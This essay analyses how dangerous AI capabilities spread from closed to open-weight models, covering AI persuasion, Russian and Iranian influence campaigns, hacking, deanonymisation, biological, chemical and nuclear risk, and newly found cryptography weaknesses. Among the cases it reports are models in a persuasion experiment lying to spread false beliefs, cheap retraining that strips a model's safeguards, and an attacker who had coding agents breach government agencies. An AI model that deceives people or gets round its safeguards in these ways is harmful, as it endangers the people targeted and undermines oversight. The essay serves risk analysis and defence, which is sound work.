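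Low response rates protect elections better than they protect individuals, because a fraudster who writes to a million people needs only a handful to answer. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes scammers using ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging than traditional scams and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. Experiments on political persuasion are a poor guide to how much money these scammers can make.

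### Trust and competing messages

People might also stop listening once they know they are talking to a machine. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most experiments measure how opinions change when participants have to take in the message, and ignore whether people regard AI outreach as legitimate. A voter who resents such outreach can delete the text, and may think worse of the candidate.

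Once people are talking to an AI, though, distrust does not seem to protect them much. Participants in the American, Canadian and Polish election studies knew they would be talking to an AI, and it still persuaded them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier research, labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. If distrust protects people, it probably does so by keeping them from starting the conversation.

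Opposing arguments look like a better defence. Costello and colleagues had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. In the conversations, models that could lie were about as good at spreading false beliefs as at removing them, but the truth had some advantage afterwards. A later correction reversed the damage, and people who had heard the case for a conspiracy seldom passed it on in mock social media posts. Those who had heard the case against one wrote noticeably better posts.

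In an election, both sides can buy the same models, and some of their effects will cancel out. But a correction works only on people who read it, and someone who has spent 14 minutes talking with one side's chatbot may not want to spend as long with the other side's. Local elections and obscure ballot measures, where there may be no opposing campaign, are probably more vulnerable than a presidential race.

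In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for an effect of AI persuasion on the US midterm elections of November 2026 and doesn't find one. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of it, but polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence that the advertisements had no effect, because a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect in the other direction. Advertisements are also the wrong test, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a message the model had written. The low response to campaign texts is much better evidence for Tadepalli's view.

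### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

OpenAI publishes reports on covert influence campaigns that use its models. It grades each campaign from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. Tadepalli notes that none of the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report, in 2024, scored above 2. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) also found no evidence that two groups of accounts, probably from China, had reached a meaningful audience.

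In October 2026, OpenAI reported two campaigns that did much better. According to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*, OpenAI placed a Russian one in Category 5, the first campaign it had disrupted at that level. The Russians tried to turn Latin Americans against Ukraine and influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia, partly with forged emails and fake audio recordings.

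KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the trick that spread furthest. The Russians said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. At least one school held such an event. A Polish news report on it led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

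Hardly any of this depended on a persuasive chatbot. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a small part of their work. They also ran a fake think tank. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026) reports that most of its original material was written by Latin American staff who did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI warned that the operators exaggerated their success, and some took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

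The Iranian campaign benefited more from AI. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to write and polish their articles, and placed almost 100 of them in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

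The same Iranian operators also used ChatGPT to write social media comments. The articles reached Category 4 and the comments Category 2. Unlike the comments, the articles appeared in publications that already had readers.

A campaign that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would not appear in OpenAI's reports, and the most successful campaigns may also be the best hidden. Linvill thinks the Russians' habit of writing their internal reports with ChatGPT helped get them caught. Operators like these were already getting the writing they needed from a closed model, so the main attraction of an open-weight model may be secrecy.

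### A cheap skill and a scarce audience

The evidence on persuasion supports the forecast that dangerous skills spread, but less firmly than the evidence on hacking does, because nobody has compared open-weight and closed models on the latest tests. It also shows a skill can spread with less effect than people feared. Models became better than champion debaters at changing minds in a text conversation, but the campaigns that reached the widest audiences still relied on fake officials, planted articles and impersonated newspapers.

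Fake sexual images are the reason not to generalise from this. This capability spread early, and thousands of people have evidently used it against women they know or follow. The two domains differ in how many people the misuser has to reach, and in that respect a fraudster with a cloned voice is more like someone making fake nudes than like a political campaign.

The limit on persuasion also depends on who has the model. Downloading a model doesn't give someone an audience, but the owner of a popular chatbot or companion app already has millions of people who choose to talk to it every day. Even the 1-point shift in Kalla's experiment would amount to 100,000 people in an app with 10 million users. If the owner ran the app on an open-weight model, no outside developer would be able to see what it was arguing for.

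## Which capabilities are likely to follow, and what else harm requires

Hacking, biological advice and persuasion have all reached open-weight models to some extent, but at different speeds and with very different consequences. A forecast for any other skill therefore has to cover how soon open-weight models will have it and what else a person would need in order to do harm with it.

### Five features that help a skill spread

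The closer a dangerous skill is to one that customers pay for, the sooner developers will improve it, whether they mean to or not. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, observes that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make frontier models valuable also seem to make them dangerous. Stephen Casper, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a model able to help with legitimate virology experiments can probably also help someone create a harmful pathogen.

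Skills also improve faster when a computer can check the answers, as it can in hacking but usually can't in laboratory work. Automatic checking isn't essential, though, since an open-weight image model followed DALL·E 2 within about four months even though no program could mark a generated picture right or wrong.

Anyone who downloads a good enough model gets the whole skill for work done entirely in text or code, but only advice for work done partly in a laboratory or workshop.

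A skill is also more likely to spread if developers can't easily leave it out, which is probably true of hacking and conversation but not of specialised biology.

Finally, a model needs data to learn from. Published papers and public code are easy to collect, while weapons laboratories and drug companies keep much of their data secret. Distillation can fill some of these gaps.

The table assesses nine capabilities on the five features. M marks an entry that rests on a test, experiment or count, and J marks a judgement.

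| Capability | Close to a paid skill | Computer can check answers | Text or code only | Hard to leave out | Training data available | Spread to open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Yes (M) | Yes (M) | Yes (M) | Yes (J) | Yes (J) | 4 to 7 months behind (M) |
| Fraud | Yes (J) | Partly (J) | Mostly (J) | Yes (J) | Yes (J) | Probably has already (J) |
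| Identifying or locating people | Yes (J) | Partly (J) | Mostly (J) | Yes (J) | Yes (J) | Probably has already (J) |
| Persuasion | Yes (J) | Partly (M) | Yes (M) | Yes (J) | Yes (J) | Probably a short lag (J) |
| Breaking cryptography | Yes (J) | Often (J) | Yes (J) | Yes (J) | Partly (J) | Likely, date unclear (J) |
| Biological advice | Yes (J) | Partly (J) | Yes, but not the laboratory work (M) | No (M) | Mostly (J) | Has already, on written tests (M) |
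| Biological design | Yes (J) | Partly (M) | No (M) | Partly (M) | Partly (J) | Many tools open from the start (M) |
| Chemical weapons | Partly (J) | Partly (J) | No (J) | Probably not (J) | Mostly (J) | Some advice probably has (J) |
| Nuclear weapons | Slightly (J) | Rarely (J) | No (J) | Probably not (J) | Little (J) | Least likely (J) |

Most of the entries are judgements, and hacking is the only domain with a carefully measured lag. Hacking also has all five features, but this doesn't confirm that the features matter, because several of them came from the study of hacking.

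Expert surveys don't help much in choosing between domains. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. Even assuming that governments and companies took practical precautions, the experts gave every risk more than a 5% chance. If the risks were independent, those estimates would imply at least a 71% chance of one or more catastrophes. The risks overlap, so the implied minimum is lower, but we can learn little about which domains are safe from a survey in which every risk was rated above 5%.

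### Fraud and finding people

A fraudster needs to write convincingly, often in a foreign language, and to keep a conversation going for days. Ordinary assistants do both, so developers can hardly leave these skills out. They also can't easily measure how well a model works for fraud, since the real test is whether a victim pays. But a criminal gang sees that result every day and can adjust its messages.

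Identifying people from scattered data is a similar case. Someone who posts under a false name may reveal their profession in one place, their age in another and a hobby in a third. Each fact fits many people, but the combination may fit only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person is a dentist in a city of a million people, where one resident in 2,000 is a dentist. That leaves 500 candidates. If one in 12 of them is in the right age range, about 42 remain, and if one in 50 of those shares the hobby, about one remains.

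A patient investigator could always unmask anonymous people by reading their posts, but the work this took protected most of them. A model can read years of posts in minutes. That saves a stalker with one target only a few days, but it lets a government try to unmask thousands of critics, which previously would have taken too much labour.

Identifying the owner of an anonymous account takes nearly the same skill that companies pay for when they search the web, check job applicants or investigate insurance claims. Developers can also train a model on public accounts whose owners are known, where they can check its answers. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of open-weight and closed models on this task, but it requires little beyond careful reading and searching, which open-weight models already do well. A lag of a few months behind closed models would hardly help the targets, because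 their old posts would still be online.

### Chemical and nuclear weapons

Chemistry resembles biology. Drug and materials companies want models that can plan reactions, and much of the dangerous knowledge is old and published. An attacker would still need to get controlled ingredients and handle them without being injured or caught. Casper says there is more uncertainty about chemical and biological terrorism than about hacking because there is less open research on it. But Casper also mentions an attack in India in which people consulted AI models about making substances such as ricin, so models evidently have some of the skill.

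Nuclear weapons are the domain with the fewest features that favour the spread of AI capabilities. Governments keep much of the engineering secret, few AI customers want help with it, and enriched material is hard to get. Better AI help with the engineering would therefore mainly benefit a state that already had the material.

This makes a recent admission by Anthropic more important. Zhang reports that in February 2026 the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The admission reflects the limits of Anthropic's tests, which didn't show that the model could give such help. As the machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons that month, current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The admission also covers several kinds of weapon,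 so we can't infer from it whether AI is close to being able to help with nuclear weapons.

### Cryptography as a new test

The forecast can be tested on cryptography, a skill that was not used to make it. Much online encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the result.

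On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed. They don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that NIST, the American standards agency, approved to withstand quantum computers. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

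OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the cryptography flaws first, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* says the National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) says that the agency had reportedly asked both companies to suspend this research, but that they appear to be continuing it.

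The skill fits the pattern well. It draws on advanced mathematics, which developers already train for, and a researcher can often check an attack by running it. If *R* is the date on which the closed models come out and *L* is the lag, open-weight models will match the skill at

*R* + *L*.

Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) repeats the UK institute's lag of four to seven months for hacking. With that lag and three invented release dates, the arithmetic gives:

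| Release of the closed models | Match after 4 months | Match after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2026 | 5 April 2027 | 5 July 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| 1 June 2027 | 1 October 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to take several years to move their systems to the newer standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. If they released the models before March, an open-weight model could catch up before they finished the move. Most hospitals and small companies will presumably take longer to move their systems.

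The wait could be much longer than the table suggests. The UK institute measured the lag on hacking exercises that people had already solved, and finding a new weakness in well-studied mathematics is a different kind of task. Open-weight models have been weakest at long, difficult work. OpenAI and Anthropic are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop such attacks, which should make this skill harder to distil.

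The lag could also be shorter. Counting from the release date makes sense if competitors learn from the released model, but if they progress independently, delaying the release won't delay them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the skill first appeared in September 2026 and that laboratories normally hold closed models for two months before release. A lag of four to seven months from release would then be six to nine months from the skill's first appearance, so open-weight models would match it between March and June 2027, even if the closed models were still unreleased.

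Theft could shorten the wait further. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third level of RAND's five-level security scale. Security at that level can resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state.

A mathematical discovery also differs from a skill because someone has to make it only once. If the methods leaked, a criminal could use them with a much weaker model, or perhaps with no AI at all. The lag between models would then hardly matter. The secrecy makes the forecast hard to test, since outsiders can't tell whether an open-weight model has found the same weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic could find out by giving new open-weight models the same problems and reporting only whether the models solved them.

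### What else an attacker needs

Zhang lists six attributes that determine what an attacker can do: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model can supply much of the skill and knowledge, but how far it can replace the other four depends on the domain.

The need for special materials is the clearest limit on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call for governments to make the practical steps of a biological attack harder, for instance by tracking dangerous materials or asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. These measures work whichever model the attacker uses. But they would not stop hackers, fraudsters or people who identify anonymous critics, because none of them need special materials.

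Money is rarely much of an obstacle in software. Casper estimates that retraining an open-weight model to remove its safeguards or improve a harmful skill costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, and many people give away versions without safeguards. Preparing a serious attack can still be expensive, as the Firefox experiment showed.

Labour matters more, because a model that works alone lets one person do work that would otherwise take a group. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* describes an attacker who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government agencies, setting the tasks and leaving the models to work out the steps. The attack compromised about 400 million records between December 2025 and February 2026. It is less clear whether AI also helps large groups organise themselves. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and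 AI Risk* (2026) expects AI to meaningfully increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, but considers help with coordination the most uncertain of the ways it might do so.

Motive is the hardest factor to measure. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the risk researcher David Manheim, who thinks the first question should be why terrorism is so rare. Most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have deep biological expertise. Amodei worries that AI will give that expertise to people who have only the motive, and that there may be many of them.

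Even people with a motive may not want the most advanced weapon. Terrorists have tended to prefer technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats?*. Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026), summarising a study by the American think tank CSIS, reports that guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade. One reason terrorists keep to familiar weapons is that testing something new gives the police more chances to notice. The CSIS study, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary."

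This history is reassuring only as long as advanced weapons remain difficult. Terrorists prefer simple methods partly because the alternatives are difficult, and a capable model might make those alternatives easier. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* finds that after the September 2001 attacks, terrorists produced only crude weapons of mass destruction that killed few people. It nevertheless expects AI and synthetic biology to make pathogens available to terrorists, many of whom are well educated. The trials with novices don't yet support that expectation, but they don't rule it out for people with some training.

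Weak defences can make up for an attacker's shortcomings, so a model that can't break into a bank may still be able to break into a school. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as particularly exposed to AI hacking.

### Which models criminals have used

Most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from the British security institute RUSI. Its examples include a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to commit investment and romance fraud and to impersonate the police. OpenAI reported that case in July 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic had documented increasing use of AI to write malware and steal passwords.

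Developers of closed models can see how people use them, so misuse of those models is much more likely to be discovered. Suppose criminals used closed and open-weight models equally often, but investigators discovered 20% of the cases involving closed models and 1% of those involving open-weight ones. Closed models would then account for 95% of recorded cases. These numbers are invented, but they show how little we can infer about the true proportions from recorded cases. Bengio and colleagues also caution that while AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images are well documented, there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

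Some evidence from outside developers' records points the same way. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group. They said the group had used major frontier systems since 2023 to make conventional weapons deadlier, plan tactics and avoid detection. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, found almost no evidence of terrorists using the open-weight models it examined, apart from one extremist chatbot. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* notes that Hugging Face alone had more than 29,000 listings for models advertised as uncensored or without safeguards.

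Criminals may have had little reason to switch models, since a criminal who can get help from a popular chatbot needn't learn to run another model. Tech Against Terrorism gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. Three in five models failed the test, and a single complete answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail. Open-weight and closed models scored about the same on average, but none of the models that had been deliberately stripped of their refusals passed.

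Child abuse imagery is an exception. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) says that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline, with little chance of anyone moderating what they make. This suggests that people will switch to open models when closed services reliably refuse them and a model on their own computer is good enough. If so, criminals' past use of closed models is a poor reason to expect that they won't turn to open-weight ones. RUSI wants Britain to clarify the police's investigatory powers before criminal use of open-weight models becomes routine.

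### What one more model adds

If criminals already use closed models, how much difference does an open-weight one make? Kapoor and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with the test of marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it.

The test corrects the common mistake of counting every dangerous answer as a new danger, even when any library has the same information. But the result depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose an open-weight model would be used in ten serious attacks a year, and in eight of them the attacker could have used a closed model instead. Its marginal risk is two attacks. If closed developers then improve their safeguards so that their models can't be used in six of those eight, the marginal risk rises to eight, although the open-weight model hasn't changed.

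So better safeguards on closed models reduce the total danger but increase the share of it that open-weight models add. A developer could justify releasing an open-weight model by pointing to another company's poor safeguards. Zhang notes that these comparisons require a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

The test is useful for deciding whether to publish a particular model, but less useful to a hospital or health ministry, which has to prepare for the total risk, whoever is responsible for it.

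### Using the adaptation time

Toner wants governments to put most of their effort into that preparation, because any fixed level of dangerous capability keeps getting cheaper to reach.

Toner accepts some restrictions. A targeted delay in releasing open-weight models gives defenders more time to adapt. Better forecasting, such as trials of biological uplift, does too, because it lets them start earlier. When pressed, some advocates of non-proliferation turn out to want something similar, a delay of a year or two rather than a permanent ban.

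Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar conclusion from the history of software. Programs called fuzzers, which feed other programs unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. They were free to download, and defenders adopted them. The internet was less secure in its early years, when teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines, but better browsers, testing and patching eventually reduced the danger.

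They also cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software. It imposed export controls, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. Court rulings and later government decisions undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison shows how much harm controls on software can do, but it makes the case against them look stronger than it is. Encryption mainly protects people, so there is a better case for releasing it without restrictions than for releasing a model that designs toxins.

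The main reply is that some domains cannot be patched quickly. A defence is ready in time only if

*D* ≤ *W* + *L*,

where *D* is the time it takes to build, *W* is the warning before a closed model shows the skill, and *L* is the lag before an open-weight model matches it. If a software company needs two months and the lag is six, it can wait until the closed model appears. If a defence against a pandemic takes three years, a six-month lag is enough only if work begins two and a half years before any closed model has the skill.

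Toner largely accepts this argument for starting early, and warns that the adaptation time may be too short, especially if AI advances quickly and several threats arrive together. There may be no time to adapt if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner still thinks governments gain more by preparing than by trying to restrict access indefinitely.

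Preparation is also politically difficult. A government can restrict a few AI companies by itself, but preparation needs legislation, money and the cooperation of thousands of organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan think this explains why governments have neglected it. Their explanation is convincing, but it is also a reason to doubt that the preparations will be ready in time.

### Software, public health and public opinion

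Software adapts fastest, though unevenly. A phone may update itself overnight, while a hospital keeps an old machine because replacing it would interrupt treatment. Cryptography adapts more slowly because both ends of a connection have to change. Switching to a new standard also won't protect messages an attacker has already recorded, if a weakness in the old standard lets the attacker decrypt them later.

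Scientists can design a vaccine quickly, but they then have to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, which was exceptionally fast. This delay makes defences that can be ready before anyone knows the pathogen more valuable, such as protective equipment, disease monitoring and drugs that work against many viruses. However, stockpiles need funding even in years without an outbreak.

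Public opinion cannot be patched as software can, but an opposing campaign can answer a false claim within hours, and most of the effect of a persuasive conversation seems to fade within months. The effects of an infection or a stolen database do not fade in this way. Habits of trust change more slowly. People could learn to ring back when a relative's voice asks for money, but a society that distrusted every recording would also disbelieve genuine evidence of crimes.

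### Which domain might come first

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), which Casper wrote with three colleagues, makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major terrorist attack that uses AI for hacking or for biological or chemical weapons. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that an attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

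Casper expects the model involved to be either open-weight or a closed model with poor safeguards. This prediction would be wrong if an attacker used a closed model with excellent safeguards, but people may be tempted to call any safeguards poor once an attack gets past them. The prediction would be stronger if someone rated each closed model's safeguards before any attack.

Casper thinks the evidence is strongest for hacking. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months, so by Casper's estimate, one might match the hacking skill of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. The date may depend on the test, since by August GLM-5.3 had outperformed Mythos 5 at triggering known flaws but not at building exploits.

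Casper also makes a much broader claim, that any harmful AI capability that can exist "will eventually widely proliferate." This claim has no deadline, so no amount of waiting could refute it. The expectation about hacking is more informative because it could prove false within weeks.

Of the three, hacking seems the most likely to cause damage on this scale first, because it needs no laboratory and a billion dollars in losses is enough. But most people capable of such attacks want money or work for a government, so the first billion-dollar AI attack may not be terrorism. Biological and chemical attacks have fewer uses besides terrorism, though they face far greater practical obstacles.

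An attack with guns, bombs or vehicles might come before any of these. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts on terrorism. The help that the former Boko Haram members described was with conventional weapons. Such an attack could kill more than 50 people, and none of the nine predictions would cover it.
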